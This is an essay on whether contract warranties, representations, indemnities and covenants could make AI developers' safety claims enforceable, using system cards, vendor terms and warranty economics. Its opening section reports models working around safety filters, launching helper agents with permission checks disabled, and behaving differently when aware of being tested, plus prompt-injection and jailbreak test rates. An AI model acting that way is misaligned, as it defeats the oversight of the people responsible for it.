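# Contractual warranties for AI developers' safety claims

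## Safety claims and how a contract warranty works

AI developers publish a system card with each major model, reporting their tests, the model's known faults and its safeguards. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model worked around safety filters or launched helper agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic writes that these "occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", where a completion is a single output of the model.

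If that figure is wrong and the true rate is five times higher, Anthropic may well face no consequence beyond a correction. Developers do correct their system cards. Anthropic discloses in the same document that Gray Swan, an outside security-testing firm, had mislabelled some test runs in earlier cards, and OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it. But a correction does not by itself entitle a customer to money. A system card is not a contract, and developers rarely repeat its claims in the contracts their customers sign.

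A safety claim is a developer's statement about how a model behaves, what it cannot do, or how the developer tested and protected it. A warranty is a contractual promise that a stated fact is or will stay true, and whoever gives it is liable if it is false. Sellers of private companies routinely give warranties about facts the buyer cannot check before signing, and lawyers have developed mechanisms to settle who pays when a warranty proves false. Whether these mechanisms could work for AI depends first on what kind of claim the developer has made.

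### Five kinds of safety claim

Safety claims fall into five kinds: test results, absence of a capability, the rate of a behaviour in use, safeguards in place, and future conduct. The kinds differ in what a customer would have to prove to show that a claim is false.

A test result describes something that has already happened. Anthropic reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in an email or web page for an AI agent to read), an attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with fifteen. Anyone with the logs could check these figures. In a separate coding test, Gray Swan used a stronger attacker trained on the test scenarios themselves, and 56.87% of attempts succeeded, or 12.80% with an extra layer of filters switched on. Both sets of figures are accurate, but they don't measure the success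 rate a customer would see.

Test results are also an imperfect guide to how a model behaves in use, because models can often tell when they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a figure from Anthropic's card for the later Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, an automated review of the model's internals linked awareness of being in a test to a concrete choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A developer could therefore warrant its test results at fairly low risk, but the warranty would give the customer little assurance about the model's behaviour in use.

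Claims that a capability is absent are harder to make precise. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of a threshold it calls CB-2, meaning that the model cannot substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 makes a weaker claim about cyberattacks: "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities." Taken literally, that sentence is true if Anthropic honestly saw no indication, even if the model has the capability. METR (2026), an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also hedged. It was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic had the chance to review and edit METR's text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 also stays below CB-2,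 but asks what higher number would have changed that decision. A customer would need to know this to prove breach.

The sentence about 0.01% of completions is a claim about how often a behaviour occurs in use. This kind of claim is closest to what a customer cares about, because losses come from events in use. But the figure comes from Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal traffic, including test transcripts, and counts only what the automated monitoring caught. A hospital or a bank would use the model for different work. OpenAI warns more generally in its amended card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

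Claims that safeguards are in place are easier to verify than claims that they are effective. Anthropic lists the protections it applies against weapons misuse, including real-time classifiers (filters that screen what goes into and comes out of the model), a bug bounty and controls against theft of the model. An auditor could confirm that these exist, but a claim about how well they work is again a claim about a rate. For example, Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026 with a new classifier that blocks one particular jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure does not cover other jailbreaks.

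Finally, developers make claims about their own future conduct. In its policy on catastrophic risks, Anthropic commits to evaluating its models regularly and publishing the findings. No test of a model could show whether such a claim is true, because that depends on what the company does.

Some public claims fit none of these kinds as they stand. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor. The phrase is based on test results, but it is too vague to warrant until someone specifies the scenarios and the size of the difference. Specifying such details is most of the work of turning a claim into a promise. It is also part of writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

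### Four forms of promise and their remedies

The same sentence can enter a deal in different legal forms, and the form determines what the customer gets if the sentence is false.

A representation is a statement of fact made to induce someone to sign a contract. If it is false, the person who relied on it may have a claim for misrepresentation. EM Law (2019), an English law firm, distinguishes fraudulent misrepresentation from negligent misrepresentation, where the speaker had no reasonable grounds for believing the statement, and innocent misrepresentation, where the speaker had such grounds. The typical remedy is rescission, which undoes the contract and requires each side to return what it received. Damages may also be available, and they aim to put the victim in the position it would have been in if it had never signed.

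Under a warranty, by contrast, the buyer keeps the contract and claims for the loss of its bargain, which Kramer Levin, a US law firm, describes as the value of the asset as represented minus its value as delivered. Unless the wording provides otherwise, the seller is liable for a false statement even if it honestly believed it, because it promised that the statement was true.

The two measures of damages can produce very different amounts. Suppose a buyer pays $100 million for a company that would be worth $110 million if the seller's statements were true, but is actually worth $80 million. Damages for misrepresentation restore the buyer to its position before the deal, so it receives $20 million. Damages for breach of warranty give the buyer the value it was promised, so it receives $30 million. If the buyer had overpaid, and the company would be worth only $90 million even if the statements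 were true, it would still receive $20 million for misrepresentation but only $10 million for breach of warranty.

*Eliminating the Phrase Represents and Warrants from Contracts* (Adams, 2015) found that US courts and most US practitioners attach no significance to whether a contract uses "represents" or "warrants", whereas English courts accept that the choice of verb affects the remedy. Kramer Levin notes that there is little law on how to calculate damages for breaches of representations and warranties, since many disputes go to private arbitration and most of the rest settle before trial.

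An indemnity is a promise to reimburse a specified loss if a particular event causes it, and it can apply even when nobody has made a false statement. Company sales usually link indemnities to warranties. *M&A transactions involving AI companies* (Ip and Smith, 2025) describes the seller's representations and warranties as a way of allocating risk and as the basis for indemnity claims when they prove inaccurate.

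The last form is the covenant, which UpCounsel, a legal-services website, defines as a promise to take or avoid some action. Breach leads to damages and sometimes to a court order to perform. Covenants suit claims about future conduct, while the other kinds of safety claim are statements of fact and can become representations or warranties. Claims about safeguards can be of both kinds. For example, a developer can warrant that a filter is running today and covenant to keep it running.

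### How a company sale runs

Consider an invented sale, at the same price of $100 million, of a small company that has trained its own AI model.

The buyer starts with checks, which lawyers call due diligence. Over several weeks, its advisers read contracts and accounts, question managers and examine the technology. They see largely what the seller shows them, and they run out of time before they have asked all their questions.

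The buyer's lawyers then ask for warranties on important points, such as that the accounts are accurate, that no lawsuit is pending and that the company owns its software. For AI companies, Ip and Smith recommend adding warranties on the ownership of models and datasets, on the legality and quality of training data and, where the use calls for them, on matters such as bias and accuracy. The seller replies with a disclosure schedule, a list of known exceptions to its warranties that is attached to the contract. It might list a dataset whose licence has expired. The buyer ordinarily cannot claim later for a problem on that list, so it accepts the problem, negotiates a lower price or asks for a specific indemnity.

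Both sides commit to the deal at signing. Closing, when the money and shares change hands, often comes weeks or months later, because regulators may have to approve the sale or the seller may have agreed to repair something first. Sellers commonly repeat their warranties as of the closing date. Part of the price, say $10 million, may go into escrow, where a third party holds it until stated conditions are met.

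Eight months later, a publisher complains that the company trained its model on the publisher's archive without permission. The seller had warranted that it held rights to all its training data, and the archive is not on the disclosure schedule. The buyer sends the seller a notice of claim that names the warranty and estimates the loss. It must do this within the survival period, the time after closing in which the contract allows such claims. If the claim is valid, payment comes from the escrow account first, or from the seller directly, or from an insurer. Griffith (2020) observes that parties to company sales now commonly use warranty insurance, which covers losses from breach of the seller's warranties, to move the risk off the seller altogether.

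The warranty settles who bears the loss if it turns out that an engineer once downloaded the archive. The seller's founder may not know about the download, and the buyer certainly could not have found out. Griffith states the usual principle, that efficient contracts place a risk on the party with better access to information. The founder can at least ask the engineers, and has good reason to do so once the answer could cost money. A seller may also agree to the warranty because it supports a higher price. If both sides put the chance of a hidden $30 million loss at 1 in 20, the expected cost is $1.5 million, and a buyer without a warranty will want at least that much off the price. A seller who gives the warranty can ask for the full price.

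Much of this also applies to AI. A developer cannot know exactly how its model will behave inside a particular hospital, but it has the test logs, the training records and the model itself, and the hospital has none of these. The comparison with a company sale is imperfect, because the seller of a company holds nearly all of the relevant history, while a hospital knows its own systems better than the developer does and decides what data the agent can reach.

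### Sold once, or supplied continuously

A bigger difference is that a company is sold once. Its warranties describe the business on one or two fixed dates, and later changes are generally the buyer's problem. A developer supplies a model continuously and keeps changing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 is dated June 9, and two days later Anthropic revised it to describe a changed set of safeguards. The new jailbreak classifier was added when the model returned to service in July. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, and the next upgrade followed about ten weeks later (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A customer who took every update would have used at least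 six configurations in five months.

Even on a single day, a customer who requests one model may get an answer from another. When certain filters trigger, Anthropic's system passes the request to an older model. In one of the coding tests for Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A warranty about "Fable 5.1" that applied only to the new model would not have covered any of the successful attacks in that test.

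An AI warranty therefore has to apply to the service as delivered and set out what happens at each update. The developer could promise that the warranted fact will stay true for the whole term, or repeat the warranty with every new version, as a seller does at closing.

### A worked example: the hospital group

The following example and its figures are invented. A hospital group pays a developer $4 million a year for an AI agent that handles 2 million sessions a year. The developer claims that the agent sends patient data to an unauthorised recipient in at most 1 session in 10,000. Each such disclosure costs the hospital group $5,000.

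If the claim is true, there are at most about 200 events a year, costing $1 million. The hospital group can plan for that. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, there are 1,000 events, costing $5 million, which is more than the group pays for the agent. What it could recover depends on the form of the promise:

| Form of promise | True rate 1 in 10,000 | True rate 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of the claimed rate | Nothing | Rescission, or damages measured against never having signed |
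| Warranty that repays losses above the claimed rate | Nothing | $4 million |
| Indemnity for every event | $1 million | $5 million |
| Covenant to keep a data filter running | Nothing, if the filter ran | Nothing, if the filter ran; otherwise the loss caused by switching it off |

Rescission is awkward here because the hospital group cannot return a year of completed sessions. The indemnity pays out even in a year when the claim holds, so a developer would presumably charge more for it. Under the warranty, the developer owes money only if its claim is false, and it owes $4 million if the true rate is 1 in 2,000. That is its entire revenue from the contract for the year, even though 99.95% of sessions had no leak.

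## What AI developers' contracts promise now

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers the hospital group's warranty in its standard business terms. Anthropic promises nothing about how its models behave. OpenAI promises that its service will match its documentation, which may or may not include a system card. Yet both companies accept uncapped liability for copyright and other intellectual-property claims, so they are willing to take on some large risks.

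### The standard terms

In Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, the company warrants that it has authority to enter into the contract and that doing so doesn't break its own corporate rules. Neither warranty covers its model. The customer, such as a hospital group, gives the same two warranties and also warrants that it has the rights to any data it submits.

Anthropic supplies the service and its outputs "as is", so the customer accepts them with any faults. It also disclaims the warranties that the law would otherwise imply, such as fitness for a particular purpose. The customer has to judge whether the outputs suit its use and where a person should review them.

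OpenAI goes a little further by warranting, in its Services Agreement of May 2025, that the services "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation" if the customer uses them as agreed. It otherwise provides the services "as is" and does not guarantee that they will meet the customer's requirements or that it will fix defects. The previous version of the agreement, the *Business Terms*, contained nearly the same warranty.

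A revised agreement took effect on January 1, 2026. In *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026), ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, quotes the same exclusion of indirect damages from the revised agreement and describes the same twelve-month cap. An edition for the US government, approved in April 2026, repeats the documentation warranty word for word.

Both developers cap their total liability at the fees the customer paid over twelve months, and both exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Anthropic applies its cap to negligence as well. OpenAI lifts its cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, and ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the same exception from the January agreement. Google sets a similar cap for its Gemini models, according to ConductAtlas' *Aggregate Liability Cap*, but reserves the right to supply the service again instead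 of paying. Supplying it again would not help a hospital whose patient records had already gone to the wrong address. Sales of companies also have liability caps, but the parties negotiate them for each deal.

The terms also let developers change what they supply. OpenAI has to notify customers of an update only if the update materially reduces the service's functionality, and customers then have five business days to say they want to leave. An update that made an agent more capable but more likely to mishandle data would probably not require notice. Anthropic can change its contract terms on 30 days' notice.

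Companies disclaim warranties whether or not they trust their products, so a disclaimer reveals little about how safe a developer thinks its model is. In *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements* (2026), ConductAtlas counts this type of clause at 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks. Netflix, for example, gives no warranty about the quality of the viewing experience. Stanford Law School's *Fixing the Galactic Disclaimer Problem in AI Warranties* nevertheless reads such disclaimers as an admission that developers have "zero confidence in the app". It also predicts, plausibly, that developers won't voluntarily give warranties on safety, accuracy and security, among other things, and proposes requiring them to do so.

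### Why copyright claims are the exception

Suppose a publisher sues the hospital group because the agent wrote a leaflet that copies the publisher's text. Anthropic promises to defend the case and pay any judgment, and its liability cap does not apply. It gives the same protection against claims about its training data. OpenAI also indemnifies customers against intellectual-property claims about its services, and its *Service terms* (2026) extend this to the text and code its models produce.

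Neither company explains in its terms why it accepts this risk but not the risk that a model misbehaves. The reasons that follow are inferences from the clauses.

An intellectual-property claim has a clear trigger, a lawsuit by someone outside the contract, and a judgment or settlement fixes the amount. The parties don't have to count leaks, agree on who was an unauthorised recipient or work out whether the hospital's own settings caused the problem.

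Both companies also reserve the right to choose the defence lawyers and run the case, with some limits on the settlements they can agree to. A developer would have to defend its training methods anyway if a rights holder sued it directly, so defending customers on the same point may add little cost.

Exclusions leave customers with the risks they control. Anthropic does not cover claims that arise from the customer's own data, from changes to the outputs or from combining them with other technology. OpenAI withdraws its protection for outputs if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant filtering or safety features. A warranty about behaviour could include a similar condition. For example, a developer could promise a maximum leak rate only to customers who keep its data filter switched on.

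Customer demand probably also matters. In 2023 Anthropic required business customers to indemnify it against almost any claim related to their access to its models, according to Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023). Anthropic now indemnifies those customers against intellectual-property claims, and the indemnity it requires from them is narrower. It seems likely that large buyers refused to accept the copyright risk and that developers gave way to win their business. If so, developers might also concede contract terms about how their models behave if enough buyers insisted.

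The risk that one flaw in a model could harm thousands of customers at once is a good reason for developers not to warrant its behaviour, but it only partly explains why they don't. Developers accept uncapped liability for claims that they trained a model unlawfully, even though a ruling against them could also expose that many customers at once.

Developers and customers indemnify each other. Customers indemnify Anthropic against third-party claims related to the data they provide, and OpenAI against third-party claims related to their content or applications. Neither obligation has a cap. If a patient whose records leaked sued the developer instead of the hospital, the developer could, on a literal reading, ask the hospital group to pay, because the claim relates to the hospital's data. Anthropic gives up this right to the extent that the claim arises from its own breach of contract or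 violation of law. OpenAI's clause has no such exception, although an arbitrator might be reluctant to apply it so broadly.

### Whether a system card counts as documentation

The value of OpenAI's warranty depends on what "Documentation" covers. OpenAI defines it as "the documentation OpenAI provides to Customer or otherwise makes publicly available". A system card seems to fit the literal wording, since it is a document about the model that OpenAI makes public. A customer could add that courts often read an unclear standard term against the company that drafted it. Anthropic's terms prevent that argument by stating that neither party counts as the drafter, but OpenAI's terms include no such statement.

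But there is a good argument that a system card is not "documentation," which in software contracts usually means the manual. OpenAI uses the word this way in its Service terms, which require customers to follow the "applicable documentation" on its developer website. An arbitrator could reasonably decide that a system card is a research report about the model and not a description of the service. Since OpenAI sends most disputes to private arbitration, customers may wait a long time for a public ruling.

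Even a customer who won this argument might gain little. A system card mostly reports test results, and a service that fails more often in a hospital than it did in testing does not obviously contradict them. The card also lists known faults, and a model that shows one of them is behaving as documented. The warranty protects the customer more where the card describes how the service works, for example by stating that a filter screens every output. If OpenAI then removed the filter, the service would no longer match the description.

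Developers also correct their cards after publishing them, and OpenAI's warranty doesn't specify which version a customer can rely on. The parties could avoid both problems by naming the card and its date in the order form and stating which of its sentences OpenAI warrants. OpenAI's rules give the order form priority when documents conflict.

Anthropic's customers have no documentation warranty, so they would have to rely on the system card directly. The contract's entire-agreement clause, which states that the written contract contains everything the parties agreed, is an obstacle to this. The documents Anthropic lists as part of its contract include the usage policy, the data processing addendum and the price list, but not system cards. OpenAI's entire-agreement clause replaces all earlier "agreements, communications and understandings".

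Suppose a salesperson emails the hospital group that the agent leaks data in fewer than 1 session in 10,000, and the group signs the contract a week later. The email is not a warranty, however specific it was, because the contract has an entire-agreement clause.

The email may still be a representation, because an entire-agreement clause settles what the parties promised, not whether one of them misled the other. Courts commonly look for a separate statement that the customer did not rely on anything outside the contract, and neither company includes one. Courts are also reluctant to let a company exclude liability for its own fraud. But the hospital group would have to prove that it relied on the email, and Anthropic applies its cap to every type of legal claim as far as the law allows. Some statutes on misleading public statements may give the hospital group another basis for a claim.

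### Surveys of AI vendor terms

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reviewed the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI in October 2023. All five supplied their services "as is", disclaimed warranties and excluded most kinds of damages. The Institute wrote that all five limited liability to $200 or the price paid, but its table marks only four as doing so. For OpenAI, it reviewed the Terms of Use, which are separate from the Services Agreement.

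A Future of Life Institute review of AI developers' contract terms found no sign that developers gave guarantees to the businesses that use their AI. The review tested an argument about the EU's AI Act, that regulators need only set duties for these businesses because they would then demand guarantees from developers. The Institute doubted that small companies had the bargaining power to get them. The terms it reviewed are now out of date, especially on intellectual property, but Anthropic still disclaims almost all warranties about its service.

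Broader figures come from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, published them through CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal technology, and Law Journal Newsletters (2025) repeated some of them that April. They compare AI vendors' contracts with those for software as a service (SaaS), meaning ordinary software that customers use online:

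| Term in the contract | AI vendors | SaaS in general |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commitment to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Cap on the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Cap on the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |

Caps on vendors' liability are about equally common in both groups. The bigger difference is that AI vendors promise less. OpenAI is among the minority of AI vendors that promise more, while Anthropic is in the majority.

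These figures need caution because Mack describes the AI contracts only as a "sampling" from various vendors and does not give their number. "AI vendor" may also cover many small companies that build products on someone else's model and have less control over its behavior than its developer does. A documentation warranty is very different from a safety warranty, so the share of vendors that promise anything specific about safety is presumably well below 17%.

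Mack also reports the vendors' defence that rigid warranties are hard to enforce because AI is probabilistic. This is a fair objection to a promise that a model will never leak data, but a much weaker one to a promise about a rate. The hospital group's figure of 1 session in 10,000 already allows for 200 leaks a year.

More recent guides suggest that the market has not settled. *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts*, released in July 2026 by the contract-software company ThoughtRiver, lists accuracy warranties and liability for AI hallucinations among the provisions "still under contention". It lists audit rights and incident notification, which are useful to a customer who later has to prove a breach, among the clauses that are becoming standard. TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* explains that the company leaves AI clauses out of its scores for how well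 a contract treats the customer because it has no stable market practice to compare them with.

### What customers can negotiate

Large customers treat standard terms as a starting point for negotiation. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) compared 880 vendors' forms with 289 negotiated technology agreements. It treated the negotiated agreements as the measure of the market and the forms as departures from it. Texas Bar Practice's *Contract Considerations for AI Vendors* (2025) warns that lawyers who buy AI tools may treat the vendor's agreement as "nonnegotiable", and urges them to consider negotiating anyway.

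Few negotiated AI contracts are public, partly because of terms like those in OpenAI's agreement, which bars each side from making public statements about it without the other's permission. Some banks or hospitals may already have safety warranties that outsiders cannot see.

One customised version is public. In April 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the US government, approved a government edition of OpenAI's agreement. It improves on the standard terms in several ways:

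| | Standard agreement | US government edition |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about the service | Matches the Documentation | Matches the Documentation |
| Usual cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| Added exceptions to the cap | None | Fraud; injury or death through negligence; any liability the law does not allow a contract to exclude |
| Customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI | Yes, without a cap | Removed, though the customer gives warranties on similar points |
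| Disputes | Mostly arbitration | Procedures for government contracts |
| Material changes to the terms | OpenAI gives notice | Both sides must sign |

OpenAI also makes two covenants about safeguards to customers in its secure government environment. It promises to run its models for them within the United States and to make reasonable efforts to keep its official security accreditation for that environment.

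The government still gets no warranty about how the model behaves. The improvements also do not show that a determined buyer can bargain for one, since OpenAI explains in an addendum that it modified terms because they were inconsistent with procurement law. A private hospital group cannot rely on that law and would have to offer something in return, such as a higher price or a longer commitment.

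### The hospital group's $4 million

In the invented example, the agent leaks data in 1 of every 2,000 sessions, and the hospital group would recover $4 million if the contract warranted the claimed rate.

Under Anthropic's standard terms, the group would probably recover nothing, because Anthropic never promised the rate in the contract. The group could try other clauses, in which Anthropic agrees to protect customers' confidential information with at least reasonable care and to comply with the privacy laws that apply to it. But these leaks happen when an agent working for the hospital, with access the hospital gave it, sends a record to the wrong person, so it would be hard to show that Anthropic had disclosed the record or been careless.

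Under OpenAI's terms, the group must sign a healthcare addendum before processing patient data. It could then argue that the published leak rate is part of the Documentation and that the service does not conform to it. OpenAI has a strong reply in its Service terms, which override the main agreement and make users of its agentic features "responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf". A misdirected patient record looks like that kind of content. The clause may not cover an agent that the group built itself on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI also disclaims liability for customer content, which includes the model's output.

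Even if a claim succeeded, the developer could dispute parts of the $5,000 cost of each leak as indirect loss. The cap would matter less at this failure rate, because after a full year the group has paid $4 million in fees, exactly what the developer would owe under a warranty. The main obstacle is therefore that the contract does not include one.

The cap also matters at higher failure rates. If the agent leaked data in 1 session in 1,000, the 2,000 leaks would cost $10 million. Leaks above the claimed rate would account for $9 million of that, and the hospital group would bear $5 million of this excess because of the cap.

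Timing could reduce the payment further, because OpenAI's cap counts only the fees paid in the twelve months before "the event giving rise to liability". If the group pays monthly and an arbitrator decides that this event was the first leak, two months into the contract, the cap is about $667,000.

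## When a warranty makes a claim believable

A warranty can help the hospital group choose between developers who all call their agents safe, even before anything leaks. Every developer can make that claim equally easily, but a promise to pay for leaks costs a developer much more if its agent leaks often. A developer's willingness to make that promise therefore gives the hospital group some reason to believe the claim.

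Economists worked out this argument around 1980, using examples such as apples, diamonds and used cars. AI contracts only partly meet its assumptions.

### Why silence counts against a seller

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) starts with facts that a buyer can check at no cost after the sale. A seller has a box that holds up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted the apples inside. The seller may say nothing but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising seven. By the same reasoning, they should assume that an unlabelled box is empty. Every seller with apples in the box therefore does best to label it accurately, even a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again.

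In this account, warranties make lying unattractive. If checking is free, an honest seller loses nothing by guaranteeing its statement, so buyers can ignore any statement that comes without a guarantee. But the statement has to be precise enough for an outsider to check, as the weight of a diamond is. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is too vague, and so is a developer's claim that its model is "significantly safer".

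Grossman's second model deals with facts about quality that are too costly to describe or check, such as how well a factory built a car. The seller promises to pay if an easily observed event occurs, such as a breakdown, so nobody has to measure the underlying quality. For an AI agent, the event could be a leak.

The central case is a full warranty, which repays the buyer's whole loss whenever the event occurs. In the invented hospital example, indemnifying every leak costs a developer $1 million a year if the claimed rate is true and $5 million if the agent leaks in 1 session in 2,000. The hospital group gets its money back either way, so it doesn't need to know which kind of developer it is dealing with.

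Suppose a developer offers to cut its price by $2 million in return for dropping the indemnity. The safer developer would lose $1 million on this deal, because dropping the indemnity would save it only $1 million. The leakier developer would save $5 million and come out $3 million ahead. The hospital group should infer that only the leakier developer would make this offer. It should refuse, because it would be taking on $5 million of losses for a $2 million discount.

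Grossman proves that the same reasoning rules out any offer short of a full warranty. A risk-averse buyer values full cover at more than it costs the seller to provide. Any other contract that earns the seller more than a full warranty would must therefore leave the buyer worse off, and a rational buyer rejects it. In the model, every seller gives a full warranty, and sellers of bad goods earn less.

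Grossman's model differs from the better-known signalling argument, which he credits to the economist Michael Spence. In Spence's argument, sellers of better goods offer larger warranties, and buyers know from the market how warranty size relates to quality. In Grossman's model, buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad ones by their warranties, but they no longer need to.

Both of Grossman's models assume that the seller knows its own quality and that outsiders can easily check the relevant fact or event. Buyers must also notice what the seller has left out and draw the right conclusion. The warranty model further assumes that the seller can pay and that buyers cannot affect how often the event occurs.

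Grossman found it surprising that sellers don't offer more warranties. He doubted that careless customers fully explained this, since people can buy theft insurance from an insurer but not from whoever sold them the burglar alarm. He also accepted that sellers will not always disclose everything when disclosure is costly. That matters for AI developers, most of whom offer no safety warranty. If drafting, monitoring and defending one cost $500,000 a year, a fairly safe developer might decline to offer it, and customers would be wrong to conclude that the developer was unsafe.

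### Warranties as a substitute for checking

Ronald Gilson, a US law professor, applied similar economics to company sales in *Value Creation by Business Lawyers* (1984). He saw the seller's representations and warranties largely as a way to reduce the cost of information. Since the seller can get the facts more cheaply than the buyer, both sides gain if the seller provides them. But the buyer can rely on the seller's statements only if the seller stands to lose money when they are wrong, which the warranty ensures.

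A warranty could save buyers of AI a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that an agent leaks in fewer than 1 session in 10,000, the hospital group would have to check about 30,000 trial sessions and find no leaks. Every other hospital considering the agent would have to do the same. The developer may already have records of millions of sessions.

### Reputation as the alternative bond

A developer that lies about safety also risks losing its customers. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when that threat is enough to make firms keep their promises without a court to enforce them. They found that the threat fails in a perfectly competitive market, even if every customer immediately hears about every broken promise. A firm that only just covers its costs has no future profit to lose, so it does better by cheating once.

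Customers therefore have to pay more than the goods cost to produce. The extra profit works like a bond, which the firm forfeits if it cheats. Investments that the firm cannot resell, such as a brand, can serve the same purpose.

In the hospital example, suppose the false claim lets the developer charge an extra $1.5 million a year. If all customers would discover the lie within a year and leave, and the interest rate is 5%, the developer makes more money by being honest as long as its profit from staying honest is more than $75,000 a year (5% of $1.5 million). Almost any developer with a profitable contract would earn more than that.

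The profit at stake has to be much larger when discovery is slow. If customers have only a 10% chance of finding out in any year, it has to exceed $750,000. Discovery may well be slow for AI agents, because a hospital that notices leaks has reasons to keep quiet about them. *Cyber Warranties* (Woods and Moore, 2020) makes the same point about security products, where commercial sensitivity prevents organisations from sharing what they know.

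An advantage of reputation is that nobody has to prove anything to a judge. Klein and Leffler give the example of a hamburger's taste, which courts can't easily measure, though customers can punish a seller if it is bad. They add that warranties are costly to specify and litigate, so the threat of losing customers may be the cheapest way to make a seller honour its guarantee. Warranties and reputation work best together. A warranty gives a single customer a remedy before other customers have heard about the problem, and the seller's wish to keep its customers makes it more likely to pay without a dispute.

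### When a false claim pays

Let m be the extra price a developer can charge because of a false claim, L the amount it must pay if a customer proves breach, and p the chance that the customer proves it. The developer can expect to lose money by making the false claim if p × L is greater than m.

A developer that knows its agent leaks in 1 session in 2,000 could charge the hospital group $1.5 million more by hiding this, but would owe $4 million if the group proved breach of warranty. If the group has more than a 37.5% chance of proving breach, the developer would do better to admit the leak rate and accept the lower price.

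The condition becomes harder to meet as the claim becomes more valuable. A true claim saves the hospital group $4 million a year. If the group paid the full $4 million for the claim, m would equal L, and a developer that lied would be no worse off than if it had been honest, even if the lie were certain to be proved. A warranty that only compensates the buyer therefore deters lying only if the buyer pays less for the claim than it is worth, or if the developer also has a reputation to lose.

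Small exaggerations are also harder to deter. Suppose the hospital group pays the extra $1.5 million to any developer that promises 1 in 10,000, and none of it to a developer that promises a slightly worse rate. A developer whose true rate is 1 in 5,000 causes 400 leaks a year, 200 more than it promised, and owes $1 million. It gains $500,000 by lying, even if the group is certain to prove the lie. A price that varied with the promised rate would avoid this, because a developer would then gain less from a smaller lie.

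A warranty also costs honest developers money. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the agent will average 200 leaks a year over 2 million sessions, with a standard deviation of about 14 (the square root of 200). The total will exceed 200 in roughly half of all years, by an average of about 11 leaks in those years. The average excess across all years is about 5.6 leaks, so the developer should expect to pay about $28,000 a year even though its claim is true.

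That is 0.7% of the developer's fee, and it can avoid nearly all of the payment by promising a higher leak rate than its true one. A developer whose true rate is 1 in 12,500 and who promises 1 in 10,000 would expect to pay less than $100 a year. These figures assume that leaks are independent, which may be wrong for software. If each fault caused 50 leaks and faults averaged four a year, the expected payment at a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would be about $195,000. This is far below the $4 million that the leakier developer would owe, so the warranty would still separate the two.

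### How the argument can fail

**The customer may be unable to prove a breach.** It has to notice each leak, keep evidence of it and show that the agent caused it. If the warranty pays only for leaks above a promised number, missed leaks reduce the payment more than proportionately. If the hospital group can prove only 400 of 1,000 leaks, 200 are above the promised number, and it recovers $1 million instead of $4 million. If it can prove only 200, it recovers nothing. The developer pays more than the $1.5 million it gained only if the group proves more than 500 leaks.

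Finding the cause of a failure may be the hardest part. *Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023) reports that investigations of cyberattacks do not consistently identify a single root cause. Attacks involve several steps across several systems, and the legal system gives victims reasons to obscure what happened. An AI agent that works across a hospital's email, records and scheduling software would raise the same difficulty.

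**A warranty can make customers less careful.** Economists call this moral hazard: people take less care when someone else bears the loss. Suppose the hospital group could prevent 100 leaks a year by spending $100,000 on tighter access controls. Without a warranty, this would save the group $500,000, so it should spend the money. But if the developer pays for every leak beyond 200 a year, and all 100 of these leaks would be beyond that number, the developer gets the whole saving and the group has no financial reason to act.

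Grossman shows that his result still holds under some moral hazard, provided that the best contract for a seller of known quality would offer the same level of cover at every quality level. The best contract would then cover only part of each loss. In practice, sellers also impose duties on the customer. Rubrik, which sells data back-up, offers a warranty against ransomware, malicious software that locks data until the victim pays. According to Rubrik's *Ransomware Recovery Warranty FAQ*, customers who miss the monthly health checks lose their eligibility. Such duties reduce carelessness, but each one also gives the seller another ground for refusing to pay.

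**Sellers who cannot pay.** A promise of $4 million does not deter a start-up that would go bankrupt before paying it.

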